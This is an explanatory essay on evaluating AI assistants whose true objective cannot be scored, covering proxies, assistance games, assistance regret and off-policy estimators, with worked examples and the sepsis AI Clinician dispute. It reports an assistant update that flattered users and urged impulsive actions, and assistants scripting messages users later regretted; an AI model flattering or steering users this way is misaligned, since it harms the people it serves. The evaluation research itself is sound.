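# Evaluating AI assistants when their true objective cannot be scored

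## What the assistant should serve and why it cannot be scored

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that use a large language model to answer requests in ordinary conversation. People use them to write code, summarise documents and make personal decisions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that, in a random sample of one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, roughly 6% of people wanted advice on what they themselves should do. Over three quarters of that advice concerned health, careers, relationships or money.

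Companies often revise their assistants, and each time they have to judge whether the new version serves users better. This is easy for some requests, such as writing code that tests can check. It is hard for a request such as "help me write to my brother", because no instrument measures how much good the reply did, and nobody can observe how the same person's month would have gone with a different reply. For such requests, evaluators can borrow methods from machine learning, medicine and economics, which share a small vocabulary.

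### Policies, rewards and proxies

A policy is the rule by which an assistant chooses what to do or say in each situation. A new model version is a new policy. A reward is a number for how good one step of an interaction was, and the value of a policy is the total reward that users would get, on average, if the company deployed it:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_t; \theta)\right]$$

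Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the assistant does in it, and $\theta$ is whatever about the user determines what counts as good. The expectation averages over users, situations and chance. $R$ is meant to capture the true objective, which is whatever the assistant should serve. Writing the true objective as $R$ assumes that it can be expressed as a number. The mathematics requires this assumption, which may be false.

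Nobody observes $R$ for a real user, so evaluators measure a proxy. Common proxies include thumbs-up ratings, the share of users who come back the following week, and scores from an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. Optimising a proxy can backfire, as when universities reward good grades to encourage learning and get organised cheating, an old example repeated in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The thesis also proves that, under fairly general conditions, a system that optimises any fixed and incomplete description of a person's preferences will cause that person arbitrarily large losses. These losses arise when what the description omits competes for resources with what it includes.

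A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same users under a different policy. Companies usually substitute an A/B test, which randomly gives some users one version of a product and the rest another. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the groups' averages estimates the effect of the version. The test works for any quantity the company can record, but it doesn't help the company choose which quantity to measure.

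### DRAFT or ASK

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her write to her brother, who has not spoken to her since their father's funeral. Under one policy, DRAFT, the assistant writes a complete message, ready to send. Under the other, ASK, it first asks what she hopes will happen, what he said last, and whether she wants to apologise. She can give either reply a thumbs-up immediately. Weeks later, she may endorse or regret what came of it, and this later view may not match her first one.

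Some evidence supports the example. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions. They found users who took word-for-word scripts for messages to partners and relatives, and about 50 instances in which users sent such messages and often regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me". Such cases were very rare, but the method could only detect regret voiced in the same conversation, so it would mostly have missed regret that came weeks later. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average, while those with signs that users had already acted against their own values got one much less often.

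This doesn't make ASK the right answer, because questions take time, and a woman who knew exactly what she wanted to say would be worse off for having to answer them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) models this trade-off formally. The user has a hidden intent, and is made worse off by reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong help. ASK is better when the expected improvement in the final message outweighs the burden of the questions. The difficulty is deciding what counts as an improvement.

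### What would count as serving her

There are at least four accounts of the true objective, and they can disagree about the sister.

- Her actual preferences. The assistant serves her if she gets what she now wants. She asked for a message, which favours DRAFT.
- Her informed preferences. What matters is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought the matter over. If a few questions would have changed what she wished to write, this favours ASK.
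- Her felt well-being. The better reply is the one that leaves her life feeling better to her, even if she would not have chosen it.
- Proper conduct in a role. The assistant should do what a good adviser or a good secretary would do in its place, and a bad outcome does not by itself show that it did wrong.

Companies draw on several of these at once. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) sets the goal that users leave "having done what you came for", which is close to actual preference. It also mentions helping users thrive, which sounds like well-being, and "guiding—not deciding" in personal matters, which is a standard of conduct. For example, OpenAI says that when a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help the user weigh the options rather than give a verdict. The statement does not rank these aims for cases where they conflict,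 so two evaluators with complete knowledge of the sister's life could still disagree about which policy served her.

### The assistance game

Much of the formal work sets that disagreement aside and assumes that the person has some reward function, whatever its content. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a person and an assistant as players in a two-player game with one shared reward, which later writers call an assistance game. The game begins with a situation and a value of the reward parameter $\theta$, both drawn at random. Only the person observes $\theta$, but both players know how likely each value was. At every step, both see the situation, choose an action each and receive the same reward, $R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)$, where the superscripts $H$ and $R$ mark the human and the robot, or assistant. The best pair of policies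 has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

Because the reward is shared, the assistant gains nothing by pursuing a goal of its own. It does better the more it learns about $\theta$, so the person has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$.

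If $\theta = 0.52$ and she thinks only of her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, since one of each would be worth 1. A robot that expects people to act this way learns only that $\theta$ is above one half. If it began by treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, its estimate is now 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to her, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. If she had made one of each, she would have lost 0.04 on her own items and gained 3.2 on the robot's, provided the robot understood the signal. ASK is similar in that the question is worth little in itself but is useful because of what the assistant learns.

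The model rests on the strong assumption that the person knows her own objective. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still starts from an objective "known to the human but, a priori, unknown to the robot".

### Three things an evaluator lacks

Someone who evaluates a deployed assistant is outside this game and lacks a score for the true objective, the counterfactual for the same users, and a gold standard (a measurement accepted as correct that can be used to check a proxy). Fixing one of these gaps can leave the others in place, though the three are easy to confuse.

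A trial can make a sound comparison and still not score the true objective. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app with a chatbot that coaches users on their well-being. Randomisation provides the comparison, but well-being has no natural unit, so researchers must choose an indicator of it. Even a perfect trial estimates only the effect on that indicator.

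Even if well-being could be measured directly, a score of seven out of ten for a user who had taken Claude's advice would show little unless we also knew what the score would have been without that advice. Anthropic reports that 22% of people in its guidance conversations mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals. Its researchers could not tell from transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. Sharma and colleagues had the same problem with their ratings, because they had no record of how the same users would have rated a different reply.

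The lack of a gold standard shows up when proxies conflict. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. Before launch, offline evaluations looked good and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had several proxies and a comparison between versions, but no accepted measurement that could show whether the testers' concern should outweigh the favourable results. It relied on the evaluations and the A/B test, launched the update, and began to withdraw it within days. It later called the launch the wrong decision, based on early usage, internal signals and its own written rules for model behaviour, which were good reasons but not a gold standard.

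An evaluation does not need a gold standard for every conversation. Doctors cannot wait to see how long each patient lives before they judge a treatment, but they can check whether blood pressure predicted survival in past trials and, if it did, use it as a surrogate endpoint. For the sister's message, it is unclear what outcome would correspond to survival.

### Assistance regret

Theorists have defined a quantity that would measure how far an assistant falls short, if an evaluator could compute it. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a person and an assistant who interact over $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the person has a preference $\theta^{(t)}$, which may differ from the last one, and acts on it. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward $r$ between 0 and 1. Assistance regret is

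$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H^*,\, \pi_A^*} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^*, \pi_A^*; \theta^{(t)}) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

The first sum is what the pair would have earned with the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, and $\alpha$ discounts that benchmark. The second sum is what they actually earned. With $\alpha$ at $1-1/e$, about 0.63, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning algorithms for both players whose regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two players share a code in advance, the rate improves to about $\sqrt{T}$. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can keep regret low in this sense against a stricter benchmark, unless two classes of computational problem are the same, which most theorists believe they are not.

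These guarantees apply to algorithms inside the model, and they require the person to follow an algorithm too. They do not give an evaluator a way to measure regret in the field. The benchmark for regret includes the reward for pairs of actions that nobody took, under the preference the person had in that round. The assistant in the model learns the reward of what it did, but without $\theta^{(t)}$ it "cannot reconstruct counterfactual rewards". If it drafted the sister's message, it cannot work out what ASK would have been worth to her. An evaluator of a real product cannot compute even the second sum, because the records contain a thumbs-up where the model has a reward.

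### Assigning the goal

Researchers can get around the missing score by assigning the user a goal in advance. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does this in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person has to build a particular house in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and sees its plan as a transparent overlay. An assistant works in the same grid but cannot see the plan. Each block correctly placed or removed earns one point, and each mistake loses one. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, so the assistant cannot check them one by one and has to infer the house from what the person does.

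A standard reinforcement learning method failed here. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. In the AssistanceZero method, a neural network predicts what the finished house looks like and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. For training, the researchers built a simulated person from recordings of five people at work and a planning algorithm. The simulated person needed an average of 245 block actions when building alone, 179 with the AssistanceZero assistant, and 241 with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper.

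Sixteen real people then took part. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with an expert human helper. The researchers varied the order of the four conditions between participants, because people get faster with repetition, and told nobody which assistant was which. They compared the number of block actions each person took with the number that person needed alone, and asked for a helpfulness rating from one to five.

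| Helper | Mean helpfulness rating (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Imitation-trained assistant | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero assistant | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Sixteen people is a small sample, but the gap between the two artificial assistants is large relative to its margin of error. The study does not show that the method beats the usual way of training chat assistants, which relies on human ratings of replies. Laidlaw and colleagues left out that comparison because it is hard to apply the usual method to a shared building task.

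The evaluation relies on the plan of the house in three ways. The plan supplies the score, since anyone can count the blocks that are still wrong. It lets the same person pursue the same goal under every condition, which is about as close to a counterfactual as an experiment with people can get. It also provides a check on the ratings, because the researchers would have known if participants had loved an assistant that put blocks in the wrong places.

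The same method can be used for conversation, though less cleanly. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a language model to play a user who follows a hidden instruction and reveals it bit by bit. In early experiments, the simulated user was too cooperative. It revealed the next part of the goal even when asked a vague question, such as whether there was anything to add, so the assistant learned to ask such questions. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training. An ASK policy could look excellent in a test like this because the simulated user is too cooperative, rather than because the policy asks good questions.

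Scoring is also harder than counting blocks. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) assigns the goal but again measures success by a proxy. Two LLM judges grade each simulated conversation from 0 to 10, and the average serves as the reward. An assistant trained this way can overfit to its judges' quirks, so the researchers used different judges for the main evaluation.

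### What an assigned goal leaves out

Good results on assigned goals are evidence that an assistant can work out what someone wants and help achieve it. An assistant that failed at this would probably fail real users too. But such results are much weaker evidence that the assistant serves people pursuing their own goals.

People often do not know what they want when they begin. The sister may find out whether she wants to apologise only when she sees an apology in writing. Hadfield-Menell studied a limited version of this, in which the person has to learn by trial which of several options is best while the assistant helps. The two could do very well if the person treated each choice purely as a signal to the assistant, but arbitrarily badly if the assistant read the signals differently from how the person meant them. Even in this version, a best option exists from the start and the person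 only has to find it.

The assistant also cannot change an assigned goal. In the Minecraft study, nothing it does can alter the plan of the house. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow preferences to change from round to round but require the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins, and they prove that learning has basic limits if preferences can depend on earlier play. A real assistant might change what the sister wants by persuading her that her brother was to blame, and then help her say so.

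The brother will read the message, so his interests may matter too. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider an assistant that acts for several people whose payoffs differ. Results from voting theory then apply, and each person may have a reason to mislead the assistant about what he or she wants. The brother, however, is not a user and gives no rating. Whether his interests belong in the true objective depends on which account of that objective is right.

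## Estimating how an untested assistant would have done from past logs

Suppose a company has chosen a score, such as the thumbs-up, and recorded it for every conversation. Before releasing a new version of its assistant, the company wants to know how that version would have scored. Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating this from records collected while another policy, the logging policy, was running. Researchers have applied these methods to medicine, robotics, tutoring and recommendation systems, where trying out a bad policy can be expensive or dangerous.

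Each record, or log, contains a situation $s$, the action $a$ that the old policy took in it, and a score $r$. If $q(s,a)$ is the average score that action $a$ earns in situation $s$, the value of a new policy $\pi$ is

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, q(s,a)\right]$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the new policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Averaging the logged scores does not give this number, because the old policy, $\pi_0$, took each action with a different probability.

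### Importance weighting, the direct method and their combination

Importance weighting corrects the proportions. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, q(s,a) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\, q(s,a)$$

The right-hand side is an average over what the old policy did, so the logs can estimate it:

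$$\hat V_{\text{IW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

In an invented example, the company has 1,000 logs of requests like the sister's. The old policy used DRAFT 80% of the time and ASK 20% of the time, and the new policy would do the reverse. Users gave a thumbs-up to 560 of the 800 drafts (0.70) and to 100 of the 200 sets of questions (0.50), so the old policy scored 0.66 overall. Each DRAFT log gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each ASK log a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimate for the new policy is (0.25 × 560 + 4 × 100)/1,000 = 0.54, which is lower than 0.66, so on this evidence the company should keep the old version.

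The correction costs precision, because 200 of the logs now carry 80% of the weight. Statisticians summarise the loss with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{800 \times 0.0625 + 200 \times 16} \approx 308$$

The 1,000 logs are worth roughly as much as ratings from 308 people who had used the new policy.

The direct method replaces the weights with a fitted model $\hat q(s,a)$ that predicts the score of any action in any situation. The evaluator averages the model's predictions over the actions that the new policy would take. In the example, the model can simply be the two observed rates, which again gives 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.54. Real requests differ from one another, so the model has to generalise from some situations to others. If it generalises badly, the estimate is wrong, and more logs of the same kind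 may not help.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weighted logs to correct the model's errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat q(s_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

Suppose the model wrongly predicts 0.70 for both actions. The direct method then gives 0.70. The ASK logs average 0.20 below the prediction, so the doubly robust estimate adds a correction of 200 × 4 × (−0.20)/1,000 = −0.16, which brings it back to 0.54. Now suppose instead that the model is right but the evaluator believes the old policy drafted 90% of the time. The ASK weight becomes 8, and importance weighting alone gives 0.92, far above the correct 0.54. The doubly robust estimate is still 0.54, because a correct model's errors average zero whatever the weights.

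If the evaluator uses weights $\hat w$ where the true ones are $w$, the expected error of the doubly robust estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi_0}\big[(w-\hat w)(\hat q - q)\big]$$

This is zero if either the weights or the model is right, and small if both are nearly right. If both are badly wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong too.

### What the logs must contain

Importance weighting needs overlap, meaning the old policy must sometimes have taken every action the new policy would take. If the old assistant never asked questions, there are no ASK logs to weight. The direct method will still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating to an action that is missing from the model's data. Logs also have no overlap with the policy of offering no assistant, because every log comes from somebody who used the assistant.

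The evaluator must also know how likely the old policy was to take each logged action. This probability is easy to record when the policy chose between two actions with an 80/20 split. For free text, the action is the whole reply, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time.

A subtler requirement is that no unrecorded cause affects both the action and the score. Suppose some users already knew what they wanted to write and others did not, and the old assistant inferred this from a stored profile that the logs omit. Decided users give a thumbs-up 80% of the time and undecided users 40% of the time, whichever reply they get. The assistant drafted for 600 decided and 200 undecided users, and asked questions of 50 decided and 150 undecided ones. These numbers produce the observed rates of 560 out of 800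 for DRAFT and 100 out of 200 for ASK. But because the choice of reply did not affect the ratings, the new policy would have scored 0.66, the same as the old one. The estimate of 0.54 would be wrong, and collecting more such logs would not correct it.

A company can reduce this danger more easily than a hospital can, because it can store all the input its model received before replying. Hidden causes can still bias the estimate if users choose which version to talk to.

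The logs must also contain the score. Most people never press the thumbs-up button, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Even if everybody pressed it, the button might record the wrong thing. Suppose the company asked the same users weeks later whether they endorsed the outcome of the reply, and 40% of the DRAFT users and 60% of the ASK users said yes. The old policy would then score 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.44, and the new one 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.56.

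| Score | Old policy (80% DRAFT) | New policy (80% ASK) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate thumbs-up | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Later endorsement | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The ranking reverses because the first calculation, though accurate, estimated the wrong quantity. No diagnostic within off-policy evaluation can detect this, because the method assumes that the score is the right quantity to estimate.

### Why long conversations defeat weighting

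An assistant usually acts several times in a conversation, and the weight of the whole conversation is the product of the weights of its turns. The effective sample size is the number of logs divided by the average squared weight, or second moment. For one DRAFT/ASK choice, the second moment is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25, so 1,000 logs have an effective sample size of about 308. Over ten independent turns of the same kind, the second moment is 3.25 to the tenth power, or about 131,000, so a million logged conversations would have an effective sample size of about eight.

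The two policies rarely produce similar conversations. At least eight of the ten turns would be questions in about two thirds of the new policy's conversations, but in only about one in 12,800 of the old policy's. A typical logged conversation, with two ASK turns and eight DRAFT turns, gets a weight of about 0.0002, while one with eight ASK turns gets a weight of 4,096. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but any single estimate will probably be far too low, because the logs will usually contain none of the question-heavy conversations that the new policy would usually produce. Occasionally the estimate will be far too high.

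Evaluators can avoid part of the loss if users give a score at every turn. They can then weight the score at turn three by the first three choices only, since later choices cannot have affected it. But people usually rate a whole experience at the end. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to recover the missing scores by spreading each final rating back over the steps that led to it. A neural network estimates a score for every step. The discounted scores must add up to the final rating, and the network incurs a penalty if it gives similar steps very different scores. Standard estimators can then use the reconstructed scores.

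Gao and colleagues tested this method on adaptive brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, a tutoring system for computer science students and a simulated question-answering task. It estimated human ratings considerably more accurately than existing estimators applied directly. But many sets of step scores are consistent with the same final rating, and the penalty is only a plausible way to choose among them. If the sister's regret came from one sentence in an otherwise good conversation, the network might not assign the low score to that sentence.

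### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute over off-policy evaluation concerns sepsis, a severe infection that leads to organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but disagree about how much of each to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a policy for choosing the doses, learned from hospital records.

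The researchers built the treatment policy from 17,083 intensive-care admissions and tested it on 79,073 others. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps and assigned each step one of 750 patient states and one of 25 dose combinations. Each patient's outcome scored plus 100 points for survival or minus 100 for death. An algorithm then found the treatment with the highest expected score in each state, choosing only among treatments that doctors had given reasonably often. The researchers repeated the process 500 times and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its expected score.

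To compare this policy with the doctors', they used a version of importance weighting that divides by the average weight. They also let the AI policy depart from its own recommendation 1% of the time, because otherwise a single disagreement with the doctor would have made a patient's weight zero. In the test hospitals, the AI policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations.

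Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that the AI Clinician paper had also evaluated, for comparison, a policy that never gave either drug, and that in most of the 500 repetitions this policy scored higher than the doctors. They attributed this to the weighting. A very sick patient who dies despite good care counts fully against the doctors. If the AI policy would have treated that patient differently, the patient's weight in its evaluation is close to zero, so the death barely lowers its score. Jeter and colleagues also built their own version from 5,366 patients and described a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours while their version advised no treatment.

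Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this reconstruction used different data and a different model, and that one patient proves little. Both objections are fair. They attributed the no-drug result to the estimate discarding everyone who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI policy could not have the same bias, because it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them.

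This shows that the AI policy did not simply prefer doing nothing. It is also an admission that the estimator had ranked withholding all treatment above real care for a reason unrelated to which was better, and the AI policy could have benefited from some less obvious selection of patients. The reply reports a simulation in which the researchers' model of sepsis predicted a mortality of 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%. But the simulated patients received the doctors' treatments, so the match does not show what would have happened under the AI policy. Komorowski and colleagues accept that "little inference can be drawn" where the two policies differ, and describe the system as nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

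*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) sets out the general problems. Three of the AI Clinician's creators were among the co-authors. Severely ill patients may get fluids earlier and still do worse than others, so early fluids will look harmful if the analysis lacks some sign of severity that the doctor could see. The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the AI policy is open to the same doubt, since doctors may depart from usual doses when something unusual is wrong with the patient.

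The number of patients whose treatment matches the new policy also falls with every decision. If doctors and the policy agreed half the time at each step, one patient in 16,384 would match through all fourteen steps, about the average number in the AI Clinician's development data. That is about five of the 79,073 patients in the test. In earlier work on a sepsis policy, Gottesman and colleagues found that a cohort of 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen. They concluded that records are most reliable for refining existing practice, where the new policy stays close to the old one, and least reliable for discovering new treatments.

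Later work has not removed these difficulties. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* examined a different learning algorithm for sepsis and found that the recommended treatments could change significantly with the choice of input measurements, the length of the time steps, the reward, and even the training's random seed. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still described "a severe evaluation challenge" and proposed a richer reward and another off-policy estimator. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician as an interactive tool to study whether clinicians would accept its advice, not whether the advice saves lives. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis therapy, says that policies of this kind need prospective evaluation before deployment.

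The AI Clinician's evaluators measured survival, which nearly everyone accepts as the right score, but the missing comparison still left the result in doubt.

### Choosing among a few replies

Off-policy evaluation is easier when an assistant chooses from a short list. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) considers logs in which one model produced a ranked list of replies and a person reordered them by preference. The paper defines a model's value as the probability that its top-ranked reply is the person's favourite, and derives all three estimators for this value.

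Their main improvement reduces the spread of the weights. They assume a person's favourite depends on which replies are on the list, not on their order. The evaluator can therefore compare how likely each model was to produce that set of replies in any order, rather than that exact ranking. Several rankings share one set, so the ratios between the two models' probabilities are less extreme. If the list contains every possible reply, both models are certain to produce the set and all the weights equal 1.

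In simulations with seven possible replies, which allow 5,040 complete rankings, the doubly robust estimator with these weights had the lowest error. The calculation requires the probability of every possible reply, and Bhargava and colleagues suggest treating each prompt's most frequent replies as the full set. That is reasonable for a question with a few natural answers, but no such list exists for a request like writing a message to an estranged brother.

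### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested the standard estimators on open-ended text. They took 5,000 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and kept the 4,961 for which they could compute all the probabilities they needed. Five policies answered every prompt:

- The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with a standard system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model).
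- The clone was the same model with the same instructions and a different random seed.
- The larger model was Llama 3.1 405B.
- The modified-prompt policy was the 70B model with different instructions.
- The "unhelpful" policy gave deliberately poor and confusing replies.

Two LLM judges scored every reply: GPT-4.1 nano, which is cheap, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. The researchers treated GPT-5's scores, which they called "oracle" labels, as the truth. They then gave each estimator between 5% and 100% of these labels and checked how well it recovered the average GPT-5 scores. With 13 estimators, five sample sizes, five label fractions and 50 random seeds, this came to 16,250 runs.

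The usual importance-weighted estimator put pairs of policies in the right order 38% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its raw weights were almost useless, with effective sample sizes below 1% of the logs for every policy except the clone. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights by making them rise or fall steadily with the judge's score, and expected the rankings to recover. The effective sample sizes rose above 80%, but the estimator still ordered only 47% of pairs correctly.

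| New policy | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, smoothed weights | Logged replies typical of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Modified prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

A high effective sample size means that a few logs don't dominate the estimate, but the logs may still differ from what the new policy would write. For example, if an evaluator gave every log a weight of 1, the effective sample size would be 100% of the number of logs, but the estimate would just be the old policy's average.

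Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure by poor coverage. They define a region of replies typical of the new policy, drawn so that it contains a share $\alpha$ = 0.9 of that policy's own replies, and measure the share $\beta$ of logged replies that fall in it, which is the last column of the table. They prove that the standard error of any estimator of this weighted kind is at least

$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

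where $\sigma$ is the smallest amount of noise in the scores within the region and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their replies inside it. Smoothing the weights cannot get below this floor. They advise against relying on logs when $\beta$ is under 70%, and only the clone passed.

The floor is real, but the coverage share seems to explain only part of the inflation in error. For the larger model, 0.9 divided by the square root of 0.19 is about 2, but the reported inflation is about 24. Most of the difference must come from the mismatch inside the region. Of the three policies that fell short, the modified-prompt policy had the best coverage but also the worst inflation, about 61.

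The probabilities were also unreliable. The clone was the same policy as the logger, so all its weights should have equalled 1, yet its raw effective sample size was 26% instead of 100%. The study attributes this partly to randomness and rounding in the service that ran the models, but it could not separate this problem from poor coverage. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer the necessary probabilities for their chat models.

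The direct method did much better, in a form that hospitals cannot use. Because text is cheap to generate, the new policy can answer the old prompts again, and the cheap judge can score the new replies. The evaluator uses a small set of GPT-5 labels on the old policy's replies to learn how judge scores map to GPT-5 labels, adjusting for length because LLM judges tend to favour long replies. Applying this calibration to the new replies' scores gives the estimate. The method needs no importance weights and no overlap between the two policies' replies, but it assumes that a calibration fitted on the old policy also holds for the new one.

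This method ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly on average. The doubly robust estimator did no better, at 94.1%, because the logs added little but noise. The calibrated direct method ranked 99% of pairs correctly with GPT-5 labels on 5% of the replies to about 5,000 prompts. This cost about $4, compared with $55 for labelling everything.

The raw judge scores already ranked 90.9% of pairs correctly, though four of the ten pairs included the deliberately bad policy, which should be easy to place. Calibration improved the size of the estimates more than the ranking. The 95% confidence intervals from the raw scores never contained the true value. With calibration, and an allowance for the uncertainty in the calibration itself, they contained it about 95% of the time.

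To test whether the calibration carries over to a new policy, the evaluator collects perhaps 50 to 200 labels on that policy's replies and subtracts the calibrated prediction from each. The differences should average zero. They did for the clone, the larger model and the modified-prompt policy. For the "unhelpful" policy they averaged −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means the calibrated judge had overrated its replies. Because of this audit, the researchers rightly did not report the uncorrected figure. After correction, the policy still came last, at about 0.48 against roughly 0.75 for the others. In a separate test on programming tasks, the audit also showed that GPT-4o mini had overrated its own work.

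An average error of zero can hide errors that cancel, for example if the judge overrates replies to one group of users and underrates replies to another. The calibration also depends on representative labels. In another experiment, on pairs of replies, the researchers supplied calibration labels with 30% wins, when the true share was about 51%. Their estimate was 0.14 too low, while a rival method that corrects for the judge's error rates stayed close to the true value.

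A more basic limit is that the main experiment used another model's ratings as the truth. If GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 both give a high score to a fluent message that the sister will regret, the residual is zero and the audit passes. Landesberg and Narayan assume that the oracle matches what people value, and they leave the choice of oracle out of scope. They intend companies to use human raters or later business outcomes instead of a model. A calibration that then held across many new versions would have something close to what medicine calls trial-level surrogacy. ASK also faces a practical obstacle, because the new policy can generate new questions for the sister but not her answers, and the message she finally sends depends on both.

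### Weighting by meaning

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) still reuses old labels but drops the probabilities. It starts with human ratings of an old model's replies and a larger set of unrated replies from a new model. The two models' replies may overlap in meaning even if the models never produce the same text. The method therefore converts each prompt and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It then weights the rated replies so that, as a group, they resemble the new ones.

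It finds the weights by optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. Each new reply carries an equal share of weight, and the cheapest plan sends that share to the nearest rated reply. In practice a smoothing term spreads it over several neighbours. The estimate has the same form as the doubly robust one:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(g_i - \hat g(z_i)\big)$$

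Here $\hat g$ is the score from a panel of small LLM judges, $\tilde z_j$ is a new prompt and reply, $z_i$ is an old one, and $g_i$ is its human rating. The weights sum to 1, so the correction cannot vanish or explode as it does with products of probabilities.

Xiang and colleagues tried to predict how often people would prefer one model's replies to those of its rivals. With one way of combining the judges, the average errors on the Chatbot Arena data were as follows.

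| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 |

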